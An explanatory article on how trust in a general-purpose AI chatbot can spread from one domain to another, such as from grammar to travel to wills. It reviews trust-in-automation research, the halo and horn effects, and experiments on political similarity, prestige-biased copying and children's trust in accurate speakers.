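# Halo effects and the spread of trust in AI systems from one domain to another

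## What does it mean for trust to cross from one domain to another?

When a person, product or machine does one thing well, people often expect it to do other things well too. Psychologists study a closely related tendency called the halo effect, in which a good impression of one attribute raises judgments of other attributes. This inference now matters in practice for AI because a single chatbot does work that people used to take to separate tools and professionals. The result may be cross-domain trust transfer, a change in trust in one domain that comes from evidence about another.

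Suppose a woman pastes her job applications into a chatbot and can see from the results that it corrects her grammar well. Some weeks later she asks it to plan a week in Portugal, and she books the trains it suggests without checking much. The next year, she asks it how to word her will and whether her sister may sign as a witness. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) starts from nearly the same story, about a student who lets an AI fix an essay and then trusts it with an itinerary for an unfamiliar city. The will adds a further risk, because a mistake in it may not be discovered until the woman can no longer correct it.

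Four different things happen in this story, or could happen next, and it is easy to run them together.

| Step | In the example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing success in domain A | The corrected sentences read better, and she notices | Her judgment of the corrections |
| Expecting success in domain B | She thinks the travel plan is probably sound before she has looked at it | Her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on travel, before and after the grammar work |
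| Relying on the system in B | She books the trains it suggested | Her choice, set against what she would have chosen alone |
| Giving it standing authority in B | She lets it book and rebook trips from her account without asking her | A permission that outlasts any single decision |

Trust can spread from one domain to another in steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A user might admire a chatbot's grammar without expecting it to plan travel well, or expect a good travel plan and still buy a guidebook. Many people who would follow a plan they had read through would never give the chatbot their card details. An experiment that measures only expectations therefore cannot show whether people would let a chatbot decide for them, however large the effect it finds.

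### The terms

A domain is a class of tasks that require the same skills and that people judge by the same standard. Drafting a will belongs to two domains, writing and law, because the document can be in flawless English and still be legally worthless. This overlap probably makes it easier for a user to miss that her trust has crossed from one to the other, because the part she can see is the writing, where the chatbot has already impressed her.

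The usual starting point for defining trust is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance means acting on the system's output. To separate trust from reliance, they use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Strictly, the woman's guess about how often the chatbot is right is a belief, and her trust is the attitude she bases on it.

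Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. An operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in their own ability. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it (their word for reliance). They found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on the automation more. This correlation doesn't show whether a person relies more on a machine as their own trust in it rises. That link may be stronger, since Lee and See report a time-series model of operators' trust that accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in their overall patterns of reliance.

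People can even trust one source more but rely more on another. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews and think-aloud sessions in which students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. Its explanation is that trust depended on what the students thought of each source's knowledge, while reliance depended on social factors, which favoured the AI. This is qualitative work with students, so it shows that the split occurs but not how common it is. Lee and See cite an older, roughly opposite result, in which people left automated aids unused more often than human ones, although their self-reports suggested that they preferred the automated aids.

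Inferring trust from reliance is no safer. A person may accept a suggestion because it matches what she already thought, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that measures of agreement do not distinguish this from other reasons for accepting it. If the woman would have taken the 9:15 train anyway, her booking reveals very little about what she thinks of the chatbot. A trust score also does not show whether her trust is sensible. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, argues that judging this requires knowing whether a user's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether the user's actions match the risk of the task.

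Authority is a standing permission to decide or act without approval of each decision. Biswas and colleagues make a related distinction between consultation, where a person asks for ideas but keeps the decision, and delegation, where she lets the system's answer stand. Their participants chose between the two afresh on every question, so their "delegation" is reliance in the sense used above, whereas authority continues beyond a single answer. Authority also comes in degrees. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents that act through a user's account, defines the permission as revocable by the user and limited in scope. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other limits that software can enforce, including an expiry date, a condition on where the permission applies, and a requirement that several people agree. The woman could, for example, allow the chatbot only to rebook trains, and only during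 one week in May.

How much authority a machine should have depends on the task as well as the machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), considers how easily a result can be verified and how far it can be undone, and calls for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. People also grant authority for reasons that have little to do with trust. Lee and See mention a proposal to give automation the final say in some time-critical decisions because the operator may not have time to engage it. A company that turns on an AI agent for all its staff gives it authority even if the staff don't particularly trust it.

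Validation is evidence that a system performs adequately on the task, and in the conditions, for which people use it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from an international quality standard, under which validation confirms that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A thousand good grammar corrections therefore validate a system for correcting grammar, but not for giving advice on a will. NIST uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep up its performance across varied circumstances, including uses that nobody anticipated. Someone who expects good legal advice from a system because it corrected her commas well is assuming robustness. She may be right, since an unvalidated system can be excellent, but she doesn't yet have evidence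 that this one is good at legal advice.

### Lee and See's account of trust in automation

Lee and See sort people's grounds for trusting machines into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. Between people, the corresponding grounds would be ability, integrity and benevolence.

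In Lee and See's account, trust based on performance alone is tied to particular tasks and situations, while trust based on process attaches to the agent rather than to specific things it has done, and rests on inferences about its general qualities. They also say that people infer the underlying process from performance, and estimate performance from what they believe about the process. Together, these two inferences can carry trust from one domain to another. The woman sees good grammar, concludes that the chatbot is careful and knows a great deal, and so expects it to draft a careful and knowledgeable will. This example is not from Lee and See.

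People can trust a system because of its purpose before it has a track record. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on that purpose. In another, people thought a television set labeled as showing only news delivered better content than a set that showed everything. The narrow label alone seems to have raised trust, which is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose machine always gains trust from its breadth.

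Lee and See also distinguish three ways in which people take in such information. Sometimes people analyse it, weighing the evidence. Often they rely on categories, rules or hearsay, as when strangers trust an engineer because of the education and regulation behind the title. In one study, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' reliability counteracted the slowing. People also have feelings about a machine, which in Lee and See's model influence analysis more than analysis influences them. Feelings and gossip are likely to be about the system as a whole, so they are poorer guides to how its reliability differs between grammar and law than a title such as "engineer", which at least names a field.

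Whatever its grounds, trust can fit the machine well or badly, and Lee and See measure the fit by calibration, resolution and specificity. (The percentages in the examples below are invented.)

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. If the chatbot answers 60% of travel questions correctly and the woman expects 60%, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts it if she expects 90% and distrusts it if she expects 30%. Both errors occur in practice. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the machines could have brought.

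Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a user tries two chatbots on travel questions. One is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, and she estimates their accuracy at 75% and 80%. Her average estimate is correct, at 77.5%, but she sees a gap of 5 points when the real gap is 35, so she may well choose between them based on price or habit.

Specificity is how far trust distinguishes between a system's functions, components and occasions of use. Suppose a chatbot is right about grammar 95% of the time, about travel 60% and about wills 40%, and a user expects it to be right 65% of the time on everything. She underrates its grammar by 30 points and overrates its legal advice by 25, so she could ignore good corrections and follow bad advice about her will. Checking only her overall trust would miss these errors, because the chatbot's three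 accuracy rates average 65%. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. Trust can also have temporal specificity, which means that it changes as the system's reliability changes. If the railway changes its timetable and the chatbot still uses the old one, her trust in its train times should drop that week.

Whether trust crosses from one domain to another depends mainly on its functional specificity, which is the degree to which a person trusts each of a system's abilities separately. If a user has a single level of trust in everything an AI system does, evidence about its grammar changes her trust in its legal advice as much as her trust in its grammar. Some change may be reasonable if systems that are good at one tend to be good at the other.

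People can keep their trust specific, at least in the settings Lee and See discuss. In studies of plant control, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. Lee and See add that how specific trust is depends on the information operators get and on what they are trying to do. The operators in these studies had separate controllers and a reason to care which one had failed.

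### Why general-purpose AI raises the question sharply

Trust in older machines stayed specific largely because the machines were physically limited. An operator has no occasion to trust a pump controller with anything but the pump. A general-purpose chatbot handles thousands of tasks under one name and in one text box, and the screen looks much the same whether the user asks about punctuation or a will. Biswas and colleagues note that research on trust in AI has mostly studied one system at one task. In their own experiment, which included grammar and travel tasks, the beliefs people formed on one task influenced their first beliefs about the next.

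Checking the results is the harder problem. Tomašev and colleagues class mathematical proofs and formally verified code as easy to verify, and open-ended research as difficult. For an ordinary user, it also matters who does the checking. The woman can judge a corrected sentence by reading it, and a travel plan by spending an hour checking it beforehand or by seeing at the station whether the train comes. To judge the will she would need a lawyer, and she may have asked a chatbot to avoid hiring one.

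In Lee and See's model, people learn what a machine can do largely by relying on it and watching what happens. But when a user cannot judge the result, she learns nothing about the system by relying on it, so she has no way to correct her trust. When she decides whether to rely on it for the will, her experience with grammar and trains may be the only first-hand evidence she has. Her inference from one domain to the other then looks less careless, since she is not ignoring better evidence of her own. But if the inference is wrong, the error can last for years because she cannot see the results that would correct it.

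Evidence from other people could fill the gap, but the breadth of the system is an obstacle here too. Buyers of a single-purpose machine can go by its designers' intended use when deciding what to trust it with, and testers have a definite set of requirements to check. A developer who offers a chatbot for almost everything sets no such limit, so almost any request counts as intended use. Someone would still have to test the grammar, the travel plans and the wills separately.

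## What is the halo effect, and how strong is the evidence for it?

The halo effect is the tendency for a rater's overall impression of a person to influence their ratings of that person's particular qualities. Raters find it hard to judge these qualities separately, even when instructed to. Saal (1980) traces the first references to this problem to 1909 and 1915, but its name comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920), who wrote of "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole."

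### Thorndike's officers

During the First World War the US Army used a rating plan by the psychologist Walter Dill Scott, in which superiors gave each officer separate marks for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. The instructions told them emphatically to estimate each quality independently of the others. Thorndike looked at whether they had managed it. One judge had rated 137 aviation cadets, and his marks for intelligence correlated at .51 with his marks for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character, figures that an early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, also reports. (At a correlation of 0 the marks for one quality would say nothing about the marks for another, and at 1 they would rise and fall in perfect step.)

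Thorndike thought such correlations were "too high and too even". They were too high because a man's physique is only weakly related to his intelligence, so a correlation of .51 between the two is hard to believe. They were too even because intelligence presumably has much more to do with leadership than with physique, yet its ratings correlated almost equally with both. Three other raters' correlations were lower but similarly even: on average, physique correlated at .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Eight judges also rated men on general ability as an officer and on flying skill. The correlations between these two ratings ranged from .47 to .91 and averaged .67, whereas Thorndike expected about .25.

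Thorndike's explanation was that a rater thinks of a man as "rather good or rather inferior" in general and lets that feeling affect each separate rating. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* (Makin, Taylor and Macpherson, 2025) repeats a different, later version of the story, in which the officers did not know their men and judged them almost entirely by looks. Thorndike's correlations could not have shown that the officers relied on looks, because they don't identify which quality, if any, influenced the others.

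A more serious weakness of Thorndike's evidence is that he judged the correlations "too high" against his own idea of the real ones. If the fitter cadets really were brighter, the ratings were partly right. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, add that a person's tastes in personality and looks can go together. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes wit and admires a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgment has influenced the other. They conclude that correlations alone cannot show that the halo effect exists.

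### Changing one attribute and measuring another

In one experiment, 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one of two filmed interviews with the same instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent. Each interview lasted about seven minutes. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed the give and take of class discussion. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion, and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they would find his looks, mannerisms and accent.

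Liking averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but a large majority of the cold group disliked it. The published test statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations on the three attributes, which is large by the usual standards in psychology.

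To check whether the teacher had simply smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. The students' ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. Silent films can't rule out that he softened his accent in the warm interview, so the accent result is the least secure of the three.

The students didn't notice any of this. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of the traits. Most students kept denying this influence when questioned further, some of them heatedly. People's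 assurances that they judged each quality on its merits are therefore poor evidence that they did so.

The experiment is limited as evidence about judgments of competence because the students rated how appealing they found the accent. An accent may well be more grating in a man one dislikes, and no fact about the accent makes that rating wrong, unlike a rating of someone's ability as a lawyer.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people fill in what they don't know. For example, they like a politician and assume his policies are sensible. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgment of things they can see clearly, such as a face. The experiment tested the strong form. The weak form is enough to explain why someone would trust a chatbot with her will because it corrected her punctuation, since she can't see whether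 the will is valid.

Landy and Sigall (1974), in *Beauty is Talent*, came closer to competence. They asked 60 male students to mark an essay from 1 to 9. Some got a well-written essay and others a poor one. A third of the men saw a photograph of an attractive woman as its writer, a third saw an unattractive woman, and a third saw no photograph. These were the average marks:

| | Attractive writer | No photograph | Unattractive writer |
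|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poor essay | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The writer's looks made a difference of 0.8 points to the good essay and 2.5 points to the poor one. Quality still counted, since the attractive woman's poor essay got a lower mark than the unattractive woman's good one. Nisbett and Wilson cite the study in support of the strong form because the men had the whole essay in front of them. They don't regard it as strictly a study of halo, because it varied a single attribute and had the men rate a piece of work. That design is an advantage for testing whether one good quality makes people overrate another. However, only 20 men saw each kind of photograph, and no women marked the essays.

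### The horn effect

Most of the difference in Landy and Sigall's results came from the unattractive photograph. Compared with no photograph, an attractive one raised the good essay's score by 0.1 points and the poor essay's by 0.5, while an unattractive one lowered them by 0.7 and 2.0. Psychologists call it the horn effect when a bad impression of one attribute lowers judgments of others. Nisbett and Wilson filmed no neutral interview, so the gap they found could come from warmth raising the ratings, coldness lowering them, or both.

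A 1993 experiment by Abikoff and colleagues showed a horn effect on a question that has a right answer. Teachers watched films of child actors and reported how often the children behaved hyperactively. They were accurate about a child who acted as if he had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but they reported much more hyperactivity than there was in a child who acted defiantly.

Good qualities can also count against a person. Sigall and Ostrove (1975) had people sentence a fictional woman who had taken $2,200. The attractive defendant got a lighter sentence than the unattractive one for burgling a home, but a heavier sentence for charming a man into investing in a company that did not exist. It seems people sometimes consider what a quality is useful for, at least when the link is as obvious as the one between looks and swindling.

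### How large is the attractiveness halo?

Attractiveness has been studied far more than any other source of halo, mostly because photographs make it easy to vary. The meta-analysis *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But...* (Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues, 1991) pooled the early experiments and found a moderate average effect, which was largest for social competence, smaller for intellectual competence, and near zero for integrity and concern for others. The effect also appears outside the West. In *Examining the "attractiveness halo effect" across cultures*, Batres and Shiramizu (2022) collected ratings of 120 faces in 45 countries and found that more attractive faces were rated higher on most of the socially desirable traits in the study.

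The best recent evidence comes from *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which compares ratings of the same people with and without a beauty filter. In the study, 2,748 raters judged original and filtered photographs of 462 people, and no rater saw the same person twice. The filter raised average attractiveness from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness also rose. The regression results imply gains of just under half a point for intelligence, 0.3 points for trustworthiness, and about three quarters of a point each for sociability and happiness. The filter also removed wrinkles, so looking younger may explain part of these gains.

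Extra attractiveness made less difference to perceived intelligence when faces were already attractive. In the original photographs, each extra point of attractiveness went with an extra 0.30 points of perceived intelligence, compared with 0.12 in the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues call this saturation, and suggest that it explains why some earlier studies, which used faces that were already very attractive, found no halo effect. The effect also depended on the gender of the person pictured. Raters found the women more attractive than the men but judged them less intelligent, especially after the filter.

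All of these raters had little to go on except a face, but Makin and colleagues also told people what the person had done. They described a student whose essay had a 50% overlap with a published article, added a photograph of an attractive or unattractive face, and asked 302 undergraduates how guilty the student was, how serious the offence was and what punishment it deserved. The undergraduates' ratings of the two kinds of face differed by more than two standard deviations for attractiveness, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations for the three questions about the offence. On each of those questions, the data were more than seven times as likely if looks had no effect as if they had one. A second study, in which psychologists judged a researcher who had manipulated his data, also found no effect, although with 42 participants it could have missed a modest one.

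Makin and colleagues warn that null results like theirs often go unpublished, so a meta-analysis of published studies will overstate the halo. This concern applies to, for example, the pooled analysis of 65 studies that Lawson (2025), in *'Beauty bias' strongly shapes who we view as leaders*, describes as showing a surprisingly strong effect of looks on who seems fit to lead. It applies less to a single large experiment such as the one with filters. The null result also concerns guilt, which is close to integrity, and the 1991 meta-analysis had already found almost no halo for integrity. There is good evidence that a photograph can create a halo for intelligence, which is closer to competence. It is much less certain that this halo persists when people have proper evidence of ability, and the main supporting result comes from Landy and Sigall's study of 60 students.

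### True and illusory halo

Thorndike's critics noticed that some of the correlation between ratings may be accurate. The psychologist William Cooper (1981), in *Ubiquitous Halo*, called the real correlation between the attributes "true halo". "Illusory halo" is the extra correlation that the rater adds.

Suppose four employees take a writing test and an arithmetic test, and their manager, who has not seen the results, also rates them. Scores run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

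| Employee | Writing, test | Arithmetic, test | Writing, manager | Arithmetic, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two sets of test scores correlate at .40, which is the true halo. The manager's two sets of ratings correlate at .80, so the illusory halo is the remaining .40. The manager ranks Ben, who writes well, one place too high in arithmetic, and David, who writes badly, one place too low.

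The link people perceive between looks and intelligence seems to be mostly illusory. Feingold (1992) reviewed studies that had measured both and found only trivial correlations between attractiveness and mental ability, although good-looking people did tend to have better social skills.

This calculation requires the test scores, and a firm that had them would hardly need the manager's opinion. This is partly why Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, objected to decades of research on ratings at work. Researchers had assumed that halo error was common, that raters caused it, that it had a true and an illusory part, that it inflated correlations between ratings, and that it did harm. Murphy and colleagues argued that each assumption was wrong or doubtful, and called for a moratorium on using measures of halo to judge ratings in applied research.

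Several earlier results supported the same conclusion. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people videotapes of performances in which the real correlation between the qualities being rated, or true halo, varied widely. The correlation between the ratings changed little, and only extreme differences in the tapes affected it reliably. If ratings barely respond to true halo, it makes little sense to subtract true halo from them and call the remainder error. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, found that individual raters did not show consistent levels of halo either. When the same raters judged different people doing different things, their halo scores on the two occasions correlated at only .18.

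Some studies found the opposite error, in which ratings correlated less than the real attributes did. Researchers called this "negative halo error", which is unrelated to the horn effect. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* proposes that careless marking causes it by adding random noise, which lowers correlations and can hide a real halo. If so, positive halo may be more widespread than the measurements suggest.

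Halo need not make ratings less accurate. The manager's arithmetic ratings contain plenty of it, yet they correlate at .80 with the arithmetic test. Another manager, who has never seen any of the four do arithmetic, would do better to copy out her ratings for writing than to guess. Those ratings would correlate at .40 with the test, while blind guesses would average zero. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, makes the general point that a departure from the correct answer in a laboratory is not always a mistake outside it. The experimenters made the Belgian's accent the same in both films, but outside the laboratory good qualities may really go together. How far they do depends on the domains, and this determines how much one success should raise expectations of another.

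A general impression helps people judge a specific quality only if the two are related, and attractiveness is not related to academic ability. In *Blinded by Beauty*, Talamas and colleagues (2016) had people judge photographs of university students. Ratings of attractiveness correlated closely with ratings of intelligence and expected grades, but not with the students' actual grades. The faces did carry a little information, since students who looked conscientious tended to have better grades. The halo had obscured this link, which became clearer once the analysis controlled for attractiveness.

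Murphy and colleagues' objection seriously weakens evidence like Thorndike's, which consists only of correlated ratings, but it does much less damage to the experiments. Landy and Sigall's markers read the same essays whichever photograph was attached, so the result does not depend on how beauty and talent correlate in the population.

### What produces it?

Fisicaro and Lance (1990) describe three possible causes of the halo effect. A rater may form a general impression of a person that influences every rating, as Thorndike thought. One salient trait may directly influence the ratings of the others. Or the rater may fail to distinguish between traits and so count the same behaviour as evidence of several. All three produce correlated ratings, but they lead to different predictions about competence.

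If the halo effect comes from a general impression of a person, whatever makes him more likeable should also make him seem more capable, even if it has no bearing on ability. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a 1988 experiment, provides some evidence of this. Students who believed a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than students who believed he was cold. It made no difference whether they thought he taught physical education or social psychology. On this model, a display of skill raises ratings of other skills only as far as it improves the overall impression, so a brilliant surgeon who is rude to everyone might not be rated any higher on other skills.

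The salient-trait model predicts that if the surgeon's skill is conspicuous enough, it will make him seem good at other things, whether or not people like him. It also predicts that a conspicuous skill will raise ratings of less noticeable skills more than the reverse. This may have happened with Thorndike's aviators, since flying is probably the first thing people notice about an aviator and could have determined the judges' ratings of his general ability as an officer.

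When a halo comes from a rater's failure to tell skills apart, its spread depends on how alike the skills look. A rater who cannot tell legal knowledge from fluent prose will treat them as one ability, but she is unlikely to confuse either with driving. This kind of halo should also shrink when raters get clear definitions and separate evidence for each skill. *Procedures in employment psychology* took this view, arguing that the average rater would not overcome the bias without help from the rating scale itself.

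The classic experiments do not settle which model is right. Nisbett and Wilson tried to vary the overall impression by varying warmth, but warmth is also a salient trait. The poor-discrimination model fits their results badly, since people can easily tell an accent from a teaching philosophy. It looks more plausible for skills that are hard to judge, such as medicine or law. To tell the models apart for competence, an experimenter would have to vary a person's skill in one field while holding their warmth constant, and then see whether people take their advice in another field.

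## Do people take advice on one subject from someone who has impressed them on another?

Most classic halo experiments measured what people thought of someone, not whether they would take that person's advice. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested both in *Epistemic spillovers*, and promised participants a bonus that depended on their performance. Participants believed that people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and this belief affected whose advice they sought and followed.

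### Political allies and coloured shapes

Americans recruited online had to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps". They thought this depended on the shapes' features, but the experimenters had chosen the blaps at random, so participants were right about half the time. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would help to interest young people in politics. After each answer they saw how another participant had responded and, for shapes, who was right.

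These other participants were really four computer programs, each shown with a photograph of an animal so that race and gender played no part. Two of them, labeled allies in the table, agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements. The other two, labeled opponents, agreed on only 20%. One program in each pair got 80% of the shapes right, and the other got 50% right, no better than guessing.

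Participants then sorted 120 new shapes. For each shape they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to hear from, saw that source's answer, and could change their own. Someone with no preference would have chosen each source 25% of the time. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 97 people and then with 101.

| Source | Share of choices, first run | Share of choices, second run | Rated skill at shapes (0–100), first run | Rated skill at shapes, second run |
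|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ally | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Guessing ally | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Accurate opponent | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Guessing opponent | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In the first run, participants rated an accurate source 6 or 7 points higher than a guessing source with the same politics. But political agreement added 12 or 13 points, although it had nothing to do with shapes, so a source who guessed but shared the participant's politics got a higher rating than an accurate source who didn't. Across all the ratings, similarity to the participant correlated at .37 with rated skill at shapes. Its correlation with actual skill was zero, so the whole .37 was illusory halo.

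Political agreement also affected whose advice people followed. In the first run, when a source gave a different answer from theirs, participants changed their answer 62% of the time for the accurate ally, 58% for the accurate opponent, 57% for the guessing ally and 42% for the guessing opponent.

People might ask their political allies because they think them more skilled, or because they would rather hear from them. Marks and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a possible intermediate cause. In the first run, perceived skill accounted for about 40% of the effect of political agreement on whom participants asked, and for nearly all of its effect on whether they changed their answers. But the experimenters did not vary perceived skill directly, so the analysis is not proof that it caused the choices.

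The second run had much the same results. Participants again chose the guessing ally more often than the accurate opponent, but this time the gap was small enough to be chance (p = .11). There is good evidence that shared politics makes people seek someone's advice about shapes, but weaker evidence that they prefer a guessing ally to an accurate opponent.

The design also gave politics an advantage. Allies and opponents differed by 60 percentage points in how often they agreed with the participant, while accurate and guessing sources differed by only 30 points in how often they were right. Participants saw each source judge just 20 shapes, so their evidence of skill was that accurate sources got 16 right and guessing sources got 10. Marks and colleagues also excluded anyone who could not reliably say which sources were more similar to them politically, which removed 57 of the 154 people in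 the first run, but they did not exclude people who could not say which sources were better at shapes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that politics generally outweighs skill.

More importantly, trust in this experiment spread from political agreement, which is not a skill. Marks and colleagues suggest that people feel warmly towards those who share their politics and let that feeling affect other judgments, or that they apply a habit of consulting like-minded people too widely. Neither explanation implies that someone who had proved excellent at shapes would gain authority on the weather.

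### Copying people whom others admire

The theory of prestige-biased learning, which Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out in 2001, predicts that skilled people will have influence outside their own field. It holds that learners would do best to copy the most skilled person available, but skill is often hard to observe. Learners can more easily see whom other people watch, copy and defer to, so they use this prestige as a sign of success. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) tested the theory.

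People who learn from someone successful have to work out what to copy. A young hunter may not know whether the best hunter in the village succeeds because of his arrows, his patience or what he eats. Henrich and Gil-White argue that finding out takes so much effort that natural selection favoured copying successful people broadly, including their opinions. They also note that some skills, such as problem-solving and emotional control, are useful in many fields. But they expected prestige to have limits, since someone with no interest in grass hockey has little reason to defer to a brilliant player.

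The theory allows for influence both within one field and across fields. Brand and colleagues argue that copying successful people from another field is useful when people who do well in one field also tend to do well in the other, and that people's readiness to do so depends on whether they think the fields are related.

To test this, they had 397 people take a live online quiz, in groups of about ten, on estimating weights, world geography, art history and identifying languages. Players could answer each question themselves or copy someone else's answer. In the first 60 questions, anyone who chose to copy could see the others' scores on that topic, and nearly always copied the top scorer. In the last 40, players could see only how often others had copied each person earlier, which was the experiment's measure of prestige. Players chose between two kinds of information, and the paper's statistical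 model implies the following preferences.

| Information on offer | What players preferred | How often they preferred it | Share of questions on which they copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige on the same topic or on a different one | Same topic | About 95% | 18% |
| Prestige on the same topic or on all topics | Same topic | About 94% | 20% |
| Prestige on all topics or on a different one | All topics | About 92% | 14% |
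| Prestige on a different topic or a random number | Different topic | About 89% | 7% |

Players clearly distinguished between the topics. They preferred prestige from a different topic to a random number, but seldom copied anyone when these were the only options.

Keeping the topics separate was mostly sensible. Players' early scores on a topic had correlations of .47 to .71 with their later scores on the same topic, and .29 to .55 with their later scores on other topics. Geography was an exception. A player's overall score, which drew on four times as many questions, predicted later geography scores better than the early geography score did (.59 against .47). If prestige followed scores, players who wanted help with geography would have done better to look at prestige on all topics, so they may have kept the topics too separate.

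The quiz made it easy to keep the topics separate because it labelled them and supplied the relevant count. A fan who hears a footballer recommend a diet has no such list of respected dietitians. Brand and colleagues mention sportspeople who give medical advice as a familiar example of influence outside a field, but their experiment doesn't measure how common such influence is.

Research outside the laboratory suggests that respected people may know no more than others about a particular subject. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, studied volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs. Members' prestige was unrelated to how well they did in a quiz, though it was related to formal positions such as captain or secretary. The study does not show that anyone takes respected members' advice on subjects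 they know no more about than others.

### What children infer from accuracy

The most direct tests of whether trust spreads from one subject to another come from research on young children. In a typical experiment, a child watches one person name familiar objects correctly while another gets them wrong, for example by calling a shoe a duck. The two then give different names to an object the child has never seen. By age three or four, children tend to believe the accurate speaker.

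Children might trust an accurate speaker because they think she knows words, or because they think she is better in every way. Patricia Brosseau-Liard and Susan Birch (2010) compared these possibilities by asking children what else the speakers would know and do. According to *The good, the strong, and the accurate* (Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris, 2011), some 4-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to know more words, but not to know more facts or to be more talented or kinder. Five-year-olds did expect her to know more facts. In related experiments, *Preschool children's interpretation of others' history of accuracy* (Brosseau-Liard, 2008) found that 5-year-olds also used a person's accuracy to predict how well she would treat others.

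Fusaro and colleagues compared accuracy with physical strength. Thirty children aged three to five watched one puppet name objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Thirty others watched one puppet lift boxes that another could not. The children then said how good each puppet would be at naming new objects, lifting things, knowing what animals eat, throwing basketballs and sharing cookies.

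Children who had seen the accurate puppet expected her to be better only at naming objects. Those who had seen the strong puppet expected her to be better at all five activities, and also thought her smarter and nicer. By the researchers' measure, 67% of children in the strength group made such broad predictions, compared with 22% in the accuracy group. It was less clear whether strength affected which puppet the children believed. Of the 28 children in the strength group who answered, 68% accepted the strong puppet's name for a new object, which could be due to chance. *Selective Cooperation in Early Childhood* also casts doubt on how much strength affects whose advice children take. Preschoolers in that study considered both strength and knowledge when choosing a partner for a joint task, but only knowledge when choosing someone to teach them a word.

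Naming a shoe correctly is not impressive, however, and the puppet who gets it wrong probably stands out more. Koenig and Jaswal, in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, compared an expert with an ordinary adult. They told 3- and 4-year-olds that one woman was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. The expert named breeds, while the other woman made only obvious remarks, such as that a dog was brown. Children who remembered which woman was the expert preferred her on 64% of questions about dogs, but on only 44% of questions about unfamiliar objects, which was no different from chance. The analysis included just 26 children, so it could have missed a small halo effect.

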